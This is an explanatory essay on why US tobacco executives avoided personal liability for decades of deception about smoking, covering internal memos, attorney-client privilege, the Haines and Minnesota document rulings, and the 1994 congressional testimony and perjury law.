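# Why tobacco executives escaped personal liability, and what that suggests for technologies with hidden harms

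## What tobacco leaders knew and what it would mean to hold them liable

Cigarette smoking causes lung cancer, emphysema and heart disease, and the nicotine in tobacco is addictive. For more than forty years after 1953, the big US cigarette companies told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful, and for much of that time they also denied that it was addictive. Their scientists, lawyers and publicists contradicted these claims in private writing. Smokers had no practical way to check the claims, which makes tobacco a standard example of a hidden harm, meaning damage that users cannot readily detect and that the maker knows more about than the public does.

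The tobacco companies eventually paid to settle the states' lawsuits, at a total of more than $200 billion over 25 years, according to *Statement by Assistant Attorney General David Ogden on the Filing* (Ogden, 1999). In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), a federal trial judge then found that the companies had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. Yet no US court has convicted a tobacco executive of deceiving the public about health, or ordered one to pay for it. The companies' leaders escaped personal liability, meaning a legal duty on an individual, and not only on the company, to pay, give up a role or undergo punishment. How surprising that is depends on what particular people knew and what the law would have required anyone to prove about them.

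### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

In late 1953, research linking cigarettes to lung cancer was frightening smokers and, in turn, cigarette makers. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, brought the heads of rival companies, including Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, to the Plaza Hotel in New York to work out a common response. Liggett was the only large company that stayed away. Accounts differ on the date. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives December 14, PBS's *A Council of War* gives December 15, and Ogden, announcing a federal lawsuit in 1999, put the meeting in January 1954. The two December dates are probably both right, because according to Trinity College's *Fake News*, a web page that draws on the historian Allan Brandt, the executives met on the 14th and then met with Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm,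 the next day.

The companies agreed that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its product was less risky than the others, according to a Hill & Knowlton planning memo quoted in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit ruling that upheld most of Kessler's judgment. In its notes from that December, which PBS describes, the firm treated the cancer findings as "a serious problem of public relations" and recorded that the executives wanted a campaign wholly in favor of cigarettes. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, who ran the firm, convinced the chief executives that they would do better to fund science than to shun it, because science could sustain doubt.

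The result appeared on January 4, 1954, as a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *TIRC Announced*, which reproduces the text. The sponsors wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also pledged to fund research into every aspect of tobacco and health. A new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, would oversee the research, with a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" as director and an advisory board of scientists who had no stake in the industry. Company presidents put their names to the statement, including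 Hahn for American, Timothy Hartnett for Brown & Williamson and O. Parker McComas for Philip Morris.

Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, and company lawyers came to direct some of the industry-funded research. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that the council lasted until it was dissolved under the Master Settlement Agreement, the 1998 deal that ended 46 states' claims against the main cigarette companies.

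The case that the presidents lied about cancer in January 1954 is weaker than people tend to assume. Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, reported in 1964. However, the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief to the Supreme Court, cites a finding that the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by the time of the advertisement. Knowing that smoke contains carcinogens falls short of knowing that it gives smokers cancer, though that knowledge makes it hard to believe that the presidents thought their product was harmless, as they professed.

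The research pledge is easier to challenge as fraud. But a broken promise is fraud only if the person making it never intended to keep it, and seventy years later nobody can question Hahn or McComas about their intentions. Historians don't have to meet that standard. Brandt, in *The Cigarette Century* (2007), and Robert Proctor, in *Golden Holocaust* (2011), both treat the Plaza meeting as the start of a deliberate campaign to manufacture doubt, and the later files support this view.

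### What the internal documents show, and about whom

Those files are public because lawsuits forced the release of millions of pages and a few people leaked more. In *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, the journalists Bergman and Zill report that Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied about 4,000 pages. The documents are very strong evidence against the companies, but some are much more useful than others as evidence against a chief executive, and the most famous are often not the most useful.

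The best known of the Williams documents is a memo of July 17, 1963, by Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson. He was commenting on nicotine research that the Battelle Memorial Institute had done for the company's British parent, and weighing the damage that the Surgeon General's coming report might do. Nicotine is addictive, he wrote, and so the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) set these words beside the industry's later testimony. SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive* adds that he proposed a new and "lavishly funded" research organization to give an appearance of concern about lung disease. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the document as a sign that top executives knew of the dangers in the early 1960s. That is plainly right about Yeaman, who was a senior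 officer as general counsel. The memo also strongly suggests that the company's president knew, but proving it would require evidence that the president read the memo or heard the same thing from Yeaman.

Two other documents come from the Tobacco Institute, the trade body that spoke publicly for the industry. In 1968 William Kloepfer, its vice president for public relations, warned its president, Earle Clements, that the industry's basic position was open to the charge of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". In May 1972 Fred Panzer, another vice president, wrote to Clements's successor, Horace Kornegay, that the industry's strategy for the previous two decades had been to create doubt about the health charge without actually denying it. Panzer admired the strategy but thought it was no longer enough.

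So the head of the trade body had been told twice in writing what his own organization was doing. But neither Clements nor Kornegay ran a cigarette company. The companies' chief executives sat on the Institute's executive committee, which, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court, had the final say over the Institute's public statements. That shows they had control over the message, but not that any given chief executive saw either memo.

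William Dunn's memo of November 1977 came from lower in the company hierarchy. Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris, wrote to Thomas Osdene, the director of research, about a planned experiment on nicotine withdrawal. He said that if the study found no withdrawal effects, the company would want to follow it up with vigor, but if the results looked like those for morphine, they would want to bury it. This is a very clear statement of intent to suppress, but it passed between two scientists, so on its own it is evidence only about Dunn and Osdene.

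The documents that reached a chief executive are less quotable. In a 1971 television interview, Joseph Cullman III, the president of Philip Morris, denied that cigarettes posed a hazard to pregnant women or their infants. Two years earlier Helmut Wakeham, his vice president for research, had told him otherwise, according to a finding that the D.C. Circuit singled out as direct evidence. In 1977 Alexander Holtzman, a company lawyer, sent Cullman what the court called a "warning" that a research project jointly sponsored by several of the companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. These records show which subordinate told Cullman what. In the 1971 interview he also publicly contradicted what he had been told, and that combination would be more useful to a prosecutor than many of the Dunn memos.

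"Doubt is our product" may be the most famous sentence in the tobacco industry archive. It comes from a Brown & Williamson paper that Trinity College lists as the work of an unknown author, so nobody can be convicted on it.

William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never talked with a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. He said that when he discussed the evidence with executives, they didn't dispute it but talked about how the company should respond. Kessler believed him, and thought it "absurd" to suppose that people so senior didn't know their public statements were false. The D.C. Circuit held that she could properly infer their knowledge from their positions and from how widely the research had circulated inside the companies.

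The companies rejected this reading. In a petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that there was no allegation or finding that any individual had said something he or she believed to be false, or had meant to defraud anyone. That claim is too strong. The appeals court had named Cullman and his interview, and it had upheld a conclusion that chief executives made or approved statements they knew to be false or misleading. The Department of Justice pointed out that the companies' counsel had told the appeals court that the companies were not challenging any finding of fact.

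But the argument has some merit as a description of the evidence a criminal prosecutor would have had. Most of the findings about what executives knew were inferred from their rank and the circumstances. Such inferences can be enough in a civil case against a company, where the judge need only find a claim more likely true than not. To convict Cullman of a crime, a jury would have had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that he had understood Wakeham and believed him.

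### The company as a separate person

The law treats a company as a separate person. It owns property, signs contracts, owes debts and pays fines in its own name. Its shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares, and its officers do not owe its debts merely because they run it. This lets people pool money and hire managers without each of them risking their personal property on every decision, and it is usually uncontroversial.

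Corporate officers are liable for frauds they personally commit, even at work and for their employer's benefit. Courts generally apply the personal participation rule, under which an officer is liable for a company's wrong only if he or she took part in, directed or approved it. Under this rule, a chief executive whose company deceives its customers is liable if he or she approved the deception, but not merely for holding the job.

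Fraud requires specific intent, the purpose of bringing about a forbidden result such as deceiving customers. A company has no mind of its own, so its guilt depends on the intent of individuals. The D.C. Circuit accordingly looked to the officers and employees who "made, ordered, or approved the statement". The companies complained that Kessler had instead used a "collective intent", combining what various employees knew to reach a finding of fraud. The appeals judges shared some of the companies' doubts about that method, but they concluded that she hadn't needed it, because the evidence supported findings about particular senior people.

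To hold Philip Morris liable for fraud, the courts had to decide that people at the company had intended the fraud. The judgment still applied only to the companies and their trade bodies, because the government had sued nobody else.

### Routes to an individual

Criminal charges carry the heaviest penalties and require the most proof. Mail and wire fraud are the obvious charges for a false advertising campaign. To prove either, a prosecutor must show a scheme to defraud, a mailing or electronic transmission that furthered it, and the defendant's specific intent to defraud. Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath about something material to the proceeding. Knowingly making a false statement to the government is a separate federal crime, even without an oath. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) covers a pattern of crimes committed through an enterprise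 and allows both criminal and civil cases. A pattern requires at least two criminal acts.

All of these depend on one person's state of mind, and most federal crimes also have a five-year time limit. That limit matters a good deal when the harm takes decades to appear and the proof is in confidential files. By the time lawyers obtained the Yeaman memo, it was far too late to prosecute any crime from 1963 unless prosecutors could tie it to a scheme that was still running.

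Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager with the power to prevent certain food and drug violations can be guilty of a crime without proof that he or she intended or even knew of them. Cigarettes were outside that system until 2009, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over them. People inside the industry understood that this exclusion mattered. In another memo, quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, Dunn asked whether Philip Morris really wanted to describe smoke as a drug: "It is, of course, but there are dangerous FDA implications". He was presumably thinking of product regulation, but drug company managers also face a risk of personal prosecution that cigarette managers did not.

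**Civil claims** by injured people need less proof. A smoker suing an executive for fraud must typically show that the executive made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant people to rely on it. The smoker must also show that he or she relied on the statement and was injured as a result. Reliance is the difficult element, because a man who smoked for thirty years because he liked it and couldn't stop may never have heard of an executive such as Joseph Cullman, let alone relied on what he said.

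A smoker who sues an executive for negligence doesn't have to prove knowledge, but must prove that the executive owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his illness. Courts often treat the duty to manage a company well as one that officers owe to the company, not to its customers, so the smoker must again look for something the executive personally did.

**Regulators** can fine individuals or remove them from their positions, usually under the civil standard of proof. The Federal Trade Commission, which policed cigarette advertising, can seek an order against a person who took part in a deceptive practice or had authority to control it. A court can bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company if the person committed securities fraud and the conduct shows they are unfit for the role. Running a cigarette company didn't require a license,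 so no agency could stop an executive by revoking one.

**Shareholders** can bring two kinds of claim, both of which protect investors and help smokers only incidentally. In a securities fraud case, they must prove that an executive knowingly or recklessly misled the market about something important and that they lost money when they traded. Such a case was at least conceivable against tobacco executives. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan examined whether Philip Morris had failed to disclose its potential liabilities to stockholders, but Bergman and Zill reported that the inquiry appeared to have ended without result.

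The other kind is a derivative suit, which shareholders bring against a company's leaders on the company's behalf, with any money going to the company. The shareholders have to show that the leaders breached their duties to the company. Carelessness is often not enough, because many companies have used state laws that let them waive directors' liability for it. In tobacco's case, the deception kept people smoking and companies profitable for decades, so for most of that time it was also hard to say what a company had lost.

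Even if a plaintiff wins by one of the civil routes, the executive may pay nothing. The company can indemnify its officers, paying their legal costs and, where the law allows, their settlements and judgments. It also usually buys directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims made against its leaders personally. Prison and a ban from office are the penalties that executives must bear themselves.

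### What exactly went unpunished

Some people in the industry did face consequences, but for other conduct. A regional manager at Brown & Williamson pleaded guilty in a case about smuggling untaxed cigarettes into Canada, Bergman and Zill reported. In 2004 a court found that eleven Philip Morris executives "at the highest corporate level" had violated its order to preserve documents. The judge barred all eleven from testifying at trial and ordered the company to pay $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each executive, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

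The puzzle therefore concerns only executives of US companies and one wrong, the decades of false statements about disease and addiction. No executive has gone to prison or paid damages for those statements, although the courts that heard the fullest evidence concluded that chief executives had made or approved statements they knew to be false.

The federal government's clearest opportunity to hold executives liable came in September 1999, when it sued the cigarette companies. Ogden alleged that the companies' chief executives had met at the Plaza Hotel and agreed on a public relations campaign "based on fraud and deception". The Department of Justice's *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999) lists nine companies and two trade bodies as defendants, but no executives. It also states that the department's Criminal Division had no pending investigation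 of the industry.

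## How lawyers and secrecy kept evidence away from individuals

Much of the evidence behind the government's 1999 lawsuit had been secret until a few years earlier. The companies had kept it in lawyers' files and refused to hand it over. They relied on two rules that any American business can use. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither rule protects a scientific finding just because somebody sends it to a lawyer, but a court can't easily enforce that limit without knowing what the papers contain.

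This secrecy helps a company and arguably helps its executives even more. The best evidence of what an executive knew is usually what his subordinates told him in writing. If scientists report to the law department instead, that evidence may be impossible to obtain or may never exist. An executive who follows a lawyer's advice in good faith can also argue that he didn't intend to deceive anyone.

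David Hardy, the senior partner at the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon and the main architect of the industry's defense, worried about what company files could prove. In 1970 he warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that evidence of "actual knowledge on the part of the defendant" that smoking was dangerous would greatly help a smoker's case. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) includes his letter in its account of how the three, as Minnesota's lawyers, obtained the industry's documents. They write as advocates, but they quote the companies' own papers at length.

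### Research under the lawyers

The Committee of Counsel brought together the cigarette companies' chief lawyers and leading lawyers from their outside law firms, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Committee of Counsel*. Two representatives of the British industry's research body visited in 1964 and reported that a "powerful policy committee of senior lawyers" led the American industry and closely controlled everything to do with smoking and health.

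The lawyers worked mainly through a program called Special Projects. Outside scientists on the board of the Council for Tobacco Research awarded its ordinary grants, but Special Projects bypassed those scientists. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged that lawyers recommended which projects to approve, that the companies accepted their recommendations, and that the Committee of Counsel received reports on the work.

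Some of the program's projects ran under the council's name, and the industry meant to publish the results. Others ran through accounts that the lawyers controlled, and the industry claimed privilege for what they produced. At a meeting of company counsel in September 1981, Edwin Jacob, an outside lawyer for the council and several companies, said the council's scientific director looked at a project first, and "If he did not like it, then it became a lawyer's special project." Jacob also said of one researcher's work, "We did not want it out in the open."

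Lawyers also stood between scientists and management inside the companies. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege for more than 2,500 reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, arguing that he had been a consultant to its legal department. Colby agreed under oath that he had done the analysis for the whole company, and said it was "channeled through the lawyers". Another Reynolds scientist, Claude Teague, had surveyed the cancer research in 1953 and found a surprising amount of evidence against cigarettes. He recalled that the company's general counsel, Henry Ramm, advised collecting and destroying the copies.

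Company presidents knew that lawyers were involved in the research. In January 1966 an attorney wrote to J.E. Bennett, Lorillard's president, that the lawyers were reviewing the industry's research to develop "some sort of a master plan", according to SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*. In April 1978 the office of Lorillard's chief executive complained in a memo that the industry had again "abdicated" the direction of its research to the lawyers, with virtually no involvement by scientists or business managers. A prosecutor could use that memo to show that the chief executive knew the research wasn't independent, but his defense lawyer could also use it to show that he wasn't running the research.

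### Gary Huber at Harvard

Gary Huber was a chest physician at Harvard who could do little for his patients with emphysema. In the early 1970s the cigarette companies offered to fund his research. His team refused at first because they didn't trust the companies, but then accepted, partly because Huber thought no solution was possible without the industry. He told this story to the PBS series Frontline in 1998 (*Dr. Gary Huber*).

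Each company sent its money for Huber's research through the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The checks named Huber and Harvard jointly, which was so unusual that the university asked to have the checks photographed. Huber also received federal money, which eventually exceeded the industry's funding. Chief executives and company scientists visited to see the work, always with a lawyer. According to Bergman and Zill, the lawyers were there to bring the conversations under legal privilege. Huber later learned that every scientist the industry funded had a lawyer as a "keeper", and that his was Hardy himself.

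A main aim of Huber's project was to produce emphysema in animals. R.J. Reynolds had already done it. In 1967 the company had opened an animal laboratory, known as the "mouse house", where preliminary tests of inhaled smoke produced what its records called "diffuse, marked emphysema". At least one competitor, Philip Morris, knew about this work. One of its memos records that, at a council meeting in December 1969, a Reynolds scientist described producing emphysema in rats with up to 500 cigarettes. Nobody told Huber about any of these results, or that Reynolds had closed the laboratory in 1970 and fired 26 scientists.

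Huber's team spent years reaching the same result. In November 1977 he announced that smoke had reduced or destroyed 21 percent of the lung walls of laboratory rats, according to *Smoking Linked To Emphysema In Lab Rats* (Tyson, 1977), an article in the Harvard student newspaper. According to Bergman and Zill, the industry cut off the research after he got his results, and his laboratory closed. Huber didn't learn of the earlier experiments until about 25 years after the project began, when Ron Motley, a lawyer suing the industry, showed him the documents. He then became a witness for the states.

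Huber believes the companies used him to buy time. The documents support him on the most important point, that the industry had the result before he started. His account of the motive depends more on his memory of remarks by Hardy, who had died by the time Huber gave the interview. It is also slightly at odds with a 1972 memo in which Frederick Haas, Liggett's general counsel, recommended funding the work and reported Huber's assurance that no research would start from the hypothesis that smoking causes disease. The industry withheld Reynolds's findings from Huber but did not suppress his own, which he published.

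Huber's work probably reached one chief executive, Joseph Cullman, in writing. Alexander Holtzman sent Cullman a warning in 1977, very likely prompted by the Harvard project. But because Holtzman was a lawyer, Philip Morris could argue for keeping even that warning secret.

### The crime-fraud exception and the Haines ruling

The crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege mattered a great deal here. A client's conversation with his lawyer about a fraud he has already committed stays confidential, but the exception removes that protection if he uses the lawyer's advice to commit a fraud or keep one going. A judge can apply it without finding anyone guilty, because it requires only preliminary evidence of a crime or fraud and of a link between it and the lawyer's work.

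Lee Sarokin, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, was the first judge to apply the crime-fraud exception to the cigarette companies. Susan Haines was suing on behalf of the estate of Peter Rossi, and her lawyers wanted the Special Projects files. The companies argued that Special Projects was ordinary preparation for lawsuits and had nothing to do with the advertised research of the Council for Tobacco Research. Sarokin read a selection of the files in private and ruled against the companies in February 1992.

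In *Haines v. Liggett Group*, Judge Sarokin started from the companies' 1954 promise of independent research, which he thought a jury could reasonably find was a fraud. He then found evidence that the lawyers' program and the council's public program were mixed together, and that the industry had diverted research that might incriminate smoking into the lawyers' program to hide it. If so, the lawyers' communications had furthered the fraud. Sarokin quoted Jacob's remarks from 1981 and wrote that "no evidence could be more damning".

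He had also opened his opinion by suggesting that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The companies appealed, and the Third Circuit reversed his decision because he had violated the statute governing how judges review magistrates' rulings. It also gave the case to another judge because of the opening passage. The appeals court never ruled that the files deserved protection, but Haines didn't get them. Her lawyers had spent millions of dollars and asked to withdraw before a court decided whether they did. An R.J. Reynolds lawyer had described this strategy approvingly in 1988, saying the company won by making the other side spend all of its money.

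### Williams, Wigand and Liggett

Over the next five years two former insiders and one company let out what the Haines lawyers had failed to get.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal, copied Brown & Williamson papers that he was sorting for a law firm. His copies reached lawyers suing the company, then members of Congress, the press and a university library. In 1995 the medical journal *JAMA* published a set of articles on them, including *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, which examined the lawyers' role in choosing outside research. The papers also showed lawyers trying to control how scientists wrote about smoking and to bring damaging research under legal privilege.

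Williams lost his job, and he defied a Kentucky court's injunction by passing the papers on. McDermott (2002) writes in *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* that Williams first tried to extort money from Brown & Williamson, and that the lawyers he was helping later gave him a paying job, a loan for a house, and help with a car and a boat. McDermott represented R.J. Reynolds and is not neutral about Williams. Still, a defense lawyer would have raised these points if Williams had ever had to testify against an executive.

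Jeffrey Wigand, vice president for research at Brown & Williamson until the company fired him in March 1993, could provide evidence missing from the papers by testifying about conversations. He secretly helped the FDA, and in November 1995 he testified under seal in Mississippi's suit against the industry. He said that Brown & Williamson edited documents to remove passages that might hurt it in court, and shipped papers abroad, out of reach of American subpoenas. He also described its use of ammonia to strengthen the effect of nicotine, and its secret development of a tobacco plant with twice the usual nicotine.

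Wigand also accused his former boss, chief executive Thomas Sandefur, of lying to Congress in 1994 when he testified that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Somebody leaked the transcript, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported Wigand's claim that Sandefur had often spoken of nicotine being addictive. The company called the charges "fantasy". It sued Wigand over his disclosures, and a federal judge barred it from questioning him for six months while investigators interviewed him.

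In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette companies, chose to cooperate with Minnesota and other states, settling with them and waiving its privilege. Privilege belongs to the client, so a company can waive it against the wishes of its former executives and lawyers. The other companies objected that many of Liggett's papers recorded their common defense and that Liggett couldn't release those on its own.

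A congressional staff report, the Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), describes some of Liggett's files. The company spent $13 million through 1978 on tumor research, which it used to develop a cigarette with tobacco treated with the metal palladium. In tests on mice, condensed smoke from the treated tobacco caused far fewer tumors than ordinary smoke. Liggett's lawyers acknowledged that "major health benefits" seemed likely, but the company never sold the cigarette. In a 1977 draft memo, Joseph Greer, the general counsel, warned that advertising such a cigarette could expose Liggett to "infinite liability", because it would imply that the company's other cigarettes were dangerous.

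In 1969 Haas, then a Liggett lawyer, objected to a magazine quotation about the health hazards of cigarette smoke because it contradicted the company's position that nobody had proved smoking harmful. His memo, addressed to named executives, is the kind of evidence that privilege had kept from prosecutors. Liggett avoided a trial in Minnesota by cooperating, but it lost control of its files and exposed its lawyers to questioning. It later agreed to cooperate with the Justice Department too.

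### Florida and Minnesota open the files

After Liggett waived its privilege, judges had to decide the question Haines had left open. In April 1997 a special master in Florida, a lawyer appointed to examine the claims of privilege, ordered the release of some Liggett papers. He found that the industry's attorneys had planned and carried out fraud and misused their position to keep research on the dangers of smoking secret. The trial judge upheld his decision that month.

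The fight in Minnesota was much larger, with the companies eventually claiming privilege for more than 230,000 documents. The judge calculated that even the 150,000 he knew of in May 1997 would take more than six years to review at five minutes each. So he had the documents sorted into categories, and his special master ruled on whole categories after reading samples. In September 1997 the special master found that lawyers had been "a driving force behind the direction of and the suppression of scientific research". In February 1998 he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused on April 6 to delay the release.

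Minnesota obtained a memo that named two company presidents. It came from the files of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent, and concerned the closing of Reynolds's mouse house. According to the memo, the heads of the American companies had tacitly agreed not to do biological research in their own laboratories, and Reynolds suddenly closed the mouse house after Cullman complained to its president that Reynolds was breaking the agreement. Reynolds maintained that it had closed the laboratory for business reasons, but the special master found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of a "gentleman's agreement".

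This comes closer than most of the archive to showing that chief executives personally suppressed research. But the memo was secondhand, and by 1998 the events were almost thirty years old. The special master had also applied only the civil standard of proof, and he was judging the companies, not Cullman.

### The case for the lawyers

McDermott's article makes a serious case for the companies, and some of it is right. A company that faces hundreds of lawsuits needs frank legal advice, and its executives won't be frank if their opponents can read the conversation later. He argues that an unpopular industry needs attorney-client privilege more than most. Ruling on the documents from samples was also somewhat unfair to the companies. By his count, the special master read fewer than one in 200 of the disputed documents, and Philip Morris had about a minute to defend each of its papers in the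 sample. The judge acknowledged that some properly privileged documents would be released with the rest.

The complaint about procedure is weaker because the companies made little use of the procedure they had. Ciresi and colleagues report that the special master let the companies call as many witnesses as they liked. They called one at the hearing on Liggett's papers and none at the four days of hearings on the other companies' papers. When they learned which documents he had picked for his sample, they promptly dropped many of their claims to those documents. Minnesota's appeals court found that the process had not significantly limited their chance to be heard, although the state's supreme court declined to rule on whether the method was proper.

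McDermott has much less to say about the substance of the objection, which was that lawyers chose experiments and hid the results. The special master pointed out that if research directors had done this work, the companies would have had to produce the records. Nobody disputed that the companies could ask lawyers how to defend a lawsuit, but some of the withheld papers were simply scientific reports from the 1950s, with titles such as "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies" and no legal advice in them. Teague's story about destroying his survey comes from a memo by Jones Day, McDermott's own firm.

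Kessler came to a similar view in 2006, when she wrote that the companies had destroyed documents while relying on "baseless assertions of the attorney-client privilege" (quoted in Maisonneuve, 2010). The rulings don't show that every lawyer acted badly or that every claim was false. The Minnesota special master excluded the council's ordinary grants, which its scientific board had approved, from his finding of fraud. But the judges who examined the files mostly agreed with Sarokin about Special Projects.

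### What happened to the lawyers

No tobacco lawyer appears from the public record to have been convicted or disbarred for managing the industry's research. Yet Geoffrey Hazard, an expert on legal ethics, wrote that the Minnesota papers showed a "perversion of the lawyer's role", and the director of the state's office for lawyer discipline suggested that the conduct might amount to obstruction of justice. When American Tobacco disobeyed orders to produce documents, the Minnesota court penalized the companies rather than any lawyer. It imposed penalties of $100,000 and then $400,000 on American Tobacco and Brown & Williamson, which had absorbed it. Nearly a decade later, in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* (2007), Guardino and Daynard were still calling for stricter oversight by the profession.

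Some of the lawyers did very well. Steve Parrish was a partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon before he became a senior vice president of Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris. ABA Journal's *Up in Smoke* reports that people in the industry praised him as a reformer. The more serious threat to the lawyers came from federal prosecutors, who were considering charging them as members of a conspiracy.

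## The federal criminal investigation of 1994 to 1999

The prosecutors who were considering charges against the lawyers had inherited an investigation that began in Brooklyn in 1992, two years before the tobacco executives testified to Congress. Federal prosecutors there had read Judge Sarokin's opinion in the Haines case and reasoned that if a judge saw enough evidence of fraud to override the companies' privilege, there was probably a fraud to charge. Andrew Maloney, the US Attorney, approved an inquiry, and his deputy Matthew Fishbein supervised it.

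The prosecutors had a promising theory. The companies had reportedly claimed $500 million in tax-deductible charitable contributions to the Council for Tobacco Research. If the council was really a public relations operation, those deductions might be tax fraud. But the prosecutors demanded more documents than they could read. "We didn't get to the heart of the case fast enough," a senior investigator told Bergman and Zill. Another source told them the team should have tried to prove that specific acts were crimes, instead of working through a million documents to get the big picture. The appeals court's reversal of Sarokin also left the most useful files with the companies, which presumably made the case harder to build. The Brooklyn inquiry lost momentum but never formally ended, and one of its prosecutors, Elisa Liang, later took its results to Washington.

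### Seven executives under oath

On April 14, 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified together before a House subcommittee on health, chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. They were William Campbell of Philip Morris, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, Andrew Tisch of Lorillard, Edward Horrigan of Liggett, Donald Johnston of American Tobacco, and Joseph Taddeo of U.S. Tobacco, which made snuff. The FDA was considering whether to regulate nicotine as a drug. Three weeks earlier, its commissioner had told the subcommittee that companies might be controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted.

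Waxman put the witnesses under oath. According to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, Campbell then read a numbered list of points, including, as the fourth, "cigarette smoking is not addictive". He compared nicotine to the caffeine in coffee. James Johnston conceded that smoking was habit-forming for some people, in the way that watching television can be. He asked the members whether they would rather fly with a pilot who had just smoked a cigarette or one who had just taken heroin. Sandefur put his statement in the record without reading it.

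The famous exchange came during questions, when Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked each man in turn to say yes or no: did he believe that nicotine was not addictive? Five said they believed it was not, and Taddeo said he didn't believe it was. James Johnston replied that cigarettes and nicotine "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction", because they didn't intoxicate anyone. Wyden said he would take that as a no and moved on, because time was short. The word "believe" was in Wyden's question, so the executives' use of it doesn't show that company lawyers had coached them to say it as a precaution.

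The executives were just as guarded about disease. Waxman asked James Johnston whether smoking caused lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, and each time he answered that it may. According to Frontline's transcript, Tisch stood by his earlier testimony, in a deposition, that he didn't believe cigarettes caused cancer, and agreed that the entire scientific community disagreed with him. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the companies agreed under pressure to hand over their animal research. Campbell called the hearing "theater bordering on circus".

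### Meehan's memo

In May 1994, Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat and former prosecutor, and other members of Congress wrote to ask the Justice Department to examine whether the hearings had revealed any crimes. The department did a preliminary review. On December 14, Meehan sent Attorney General Janet Reno a much longer document, a prosecution memo setting out the evidence and law for a proposed case. *Meehan Memo* (Meehan, 1994) reproduces part of it.

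Meehan named eight manufacturers and ten of their executives and scientists, including all seven men who had testified. He also named trade bodies and their officials, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon and one of its partners. He wanted a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in secret, can compel testimony and documents, and decides whether to indict. He listed perjury first, then mail and wire fraud, false statements to the government, conspiracy, racketeering and possible tax violations.

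Department procedure required Reno to open a preliminary inquiry when a member of Congress asked for one. Bergman and Zill's sources thought her department had little enthusiasm for this one. The memo went to two experienced prosecutors, Jimmye Warren and Richard Wiedis.

### Proving perjury

The perjury statute punishes a person who has sworn to testify truly and then willfully states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". Campbell's answer to Wyden, "I believe nicotine is not addictive", easily meets the oath and materiality requirements. The subcommittee was entitled to administer the oath he took, and the answer was material because the members were asking about nicotine to decide how the government should treat cigarettes. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the statement was false and that Campbell made it willfully, knowing it was false.

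Campbell's statement was about his own belief, so evidence that nicotine is addictive could not by itself prove the statement false. Prosecutors would need evidence that Campbell privately thought nicotine was addictive. Willfulness would then be easy to prove, since people rarely misreport their own beliefs by accident.

An old rule makes perjury harder to prove. To show that a sworn statement was false, the prosecutor needs either two witnesses or one witness and independent evidence that supports their testimony. Congress abolished this rule in 1970 for lies told in court or to a grand jury, but not for lies told to Congress. Some courts have relaxed it when the lie is about the speaker's own state of mind, because direct evidence of that is so rare.

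Lawyers who discuss the 1994 testimony also tend to cite *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy proceedings. A creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead, and that the questioner is responsible for pressing for a straight answer.

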